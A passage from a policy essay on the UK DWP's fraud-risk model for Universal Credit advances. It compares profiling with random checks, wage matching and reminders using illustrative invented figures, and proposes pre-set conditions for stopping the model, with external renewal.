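Defenders can also argue that fraud harms honest claimants. Identity theft may leave victims unable to claim in their own names, and claimants who are overpaid by mistake have to repay the money later. A ban could also make checks more burdensome. Until DWP introduced the model and its other data-driven controls, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance. For people who need money quickly, that could be worse than a small chance of a day's delay. The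 strength of this argument for a particular model depends on how much fraud the model prevents, and DWP has not shown that for advances.

### Alternatives to profiling

Suppose an office pays 100,000 claimants and overpays 2,000 of them. A manual check costs the office £50 and takes an honest claimant two hours. The table uses invented figures to compare five approaches. A data link for matching wages costs £100,000 and produces 900 mismatches for staff to check, of which 720 are real. Reminders cost 50p each, take a minute to read, and lead 400 people to correct their claims.

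| Approach | Overpaid claims corrected | Cost to the office | Cost per corrected claim | Hours taken from honest claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 checks chosen by a profile | 500 | £250,000 | £500 | 9,000 |
| 5,000 random checks | 100 | £250,000 | £2,500 | 9,800 |
| Checking everyone | 2,000 | £5,000,000 | £2,500 | 196,000 |
| Matching wages with tax records | 720 | £145,000 | £201 | 360 |
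| Reminding everyone to report changes | 400 | £50,000 | £125 | 1,600 |

Random checks spread the burden fairly, but they are better for measuring overpayments than for finding them cheaply. Specially trained DWP staff already review a random sample of benefit cases each year, and DWP could do the same for advances.

Verification at source, which compares a claim with another authority's records, can be cheap and place little burden on honest people if the records are accurate. Schofield told MPs that DWP now has the funding to go through all the digital alerts it receives from the tax authority, which would stop many overpayments from building up (UK Parliament). Household composition is harder to verify. MPs complained in May 2026 that DWP had offered no specific plan for checking it with the Department for Education, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). Matching also gives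 more officials access to personal data, and careless comparisons did serious damage in Robodebt and MiDAS.

Prevention works best against honest mistakes. The British government plans periodic messages reminding Universal Credit claimants to confirm changes in their circumstances (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Reminders will not stop identity thieves, so an office still needs checks on identity and bank accounts. But if wage matching and reminders correct most overpayments, fewer remain for a profile to find, and the office should judge the profile by what it adds to those measures.

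### Conditions for stopping

An operator that sets its limits after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to keep the system running. The following conditions, written before launch, would suit a model that selects requests for a short check, though another office might choose different numbers.

| What the office measures | When it stops the model |
|---|---|
| Value | Over a year, the extra fraud prevented compared with random checks is worth less than the model costs to run. |
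| Accuracy | The hit rate is less than twice that of random checks in two consecutive half-years. |
| Weak evidence against a group | The model flags a group more than 1.25 times as often as the comparison group, and the group's hit rate is below 80% of the comparison group's. |
| Unequal burden | The model flags a group more than 1.25 times as often, another version would narrow the gap by at least half while finding 95% as much fraud, and the office has not adopted it within 90 days. |
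| Missing tests | A year after launch, the office still cannot compare flag rates by ethnicity, sex and disability. |
| Delay | More than one in 20 honest people flagged wait longer than three days. |
| Wrongful refusals | A second team re-examines a random sample of refusals without seeing the reasons for them, and disagrees with more than 10%. |

Based on DWP's published figures, the advances model would meet the accuracy requirement. But DWP would have to stop using it because of its results for people aged 55 to 65, and because DWP cannot test for most protected traits. The gap for non-UK nationals would require DWP to look for a better version. Nobody outside the department can check whether the model meets the condition on value, because DWP has not disclosed the cost.

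The condition on value could also lead the office to stop a model that is useful mainly as a deterrent. Before stopping it for that reason, the office could switch it off in a few randomly chosen regions for three months and see whether random checks find more fraud there. The office should also set in advance how many cases the group comparisons need to rule out chance.

Permission to use the model should expire after a year unless someone outside the team that runs it renews it. The team then has to show why the model should stay in use, and if the team produces no assessment, the model is switched off. DWP has promised MPs that analysts who do not run its systems will oversee the fairness analyses, and the same separation would help with the renewal decision.

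The conditions should also specify what will replace the model, so that the office doesn't return to biased caseworkers, as Amsterdam did. An office that has kept a random sample and record checks running alongside its model can expand them the day it switches the model off.
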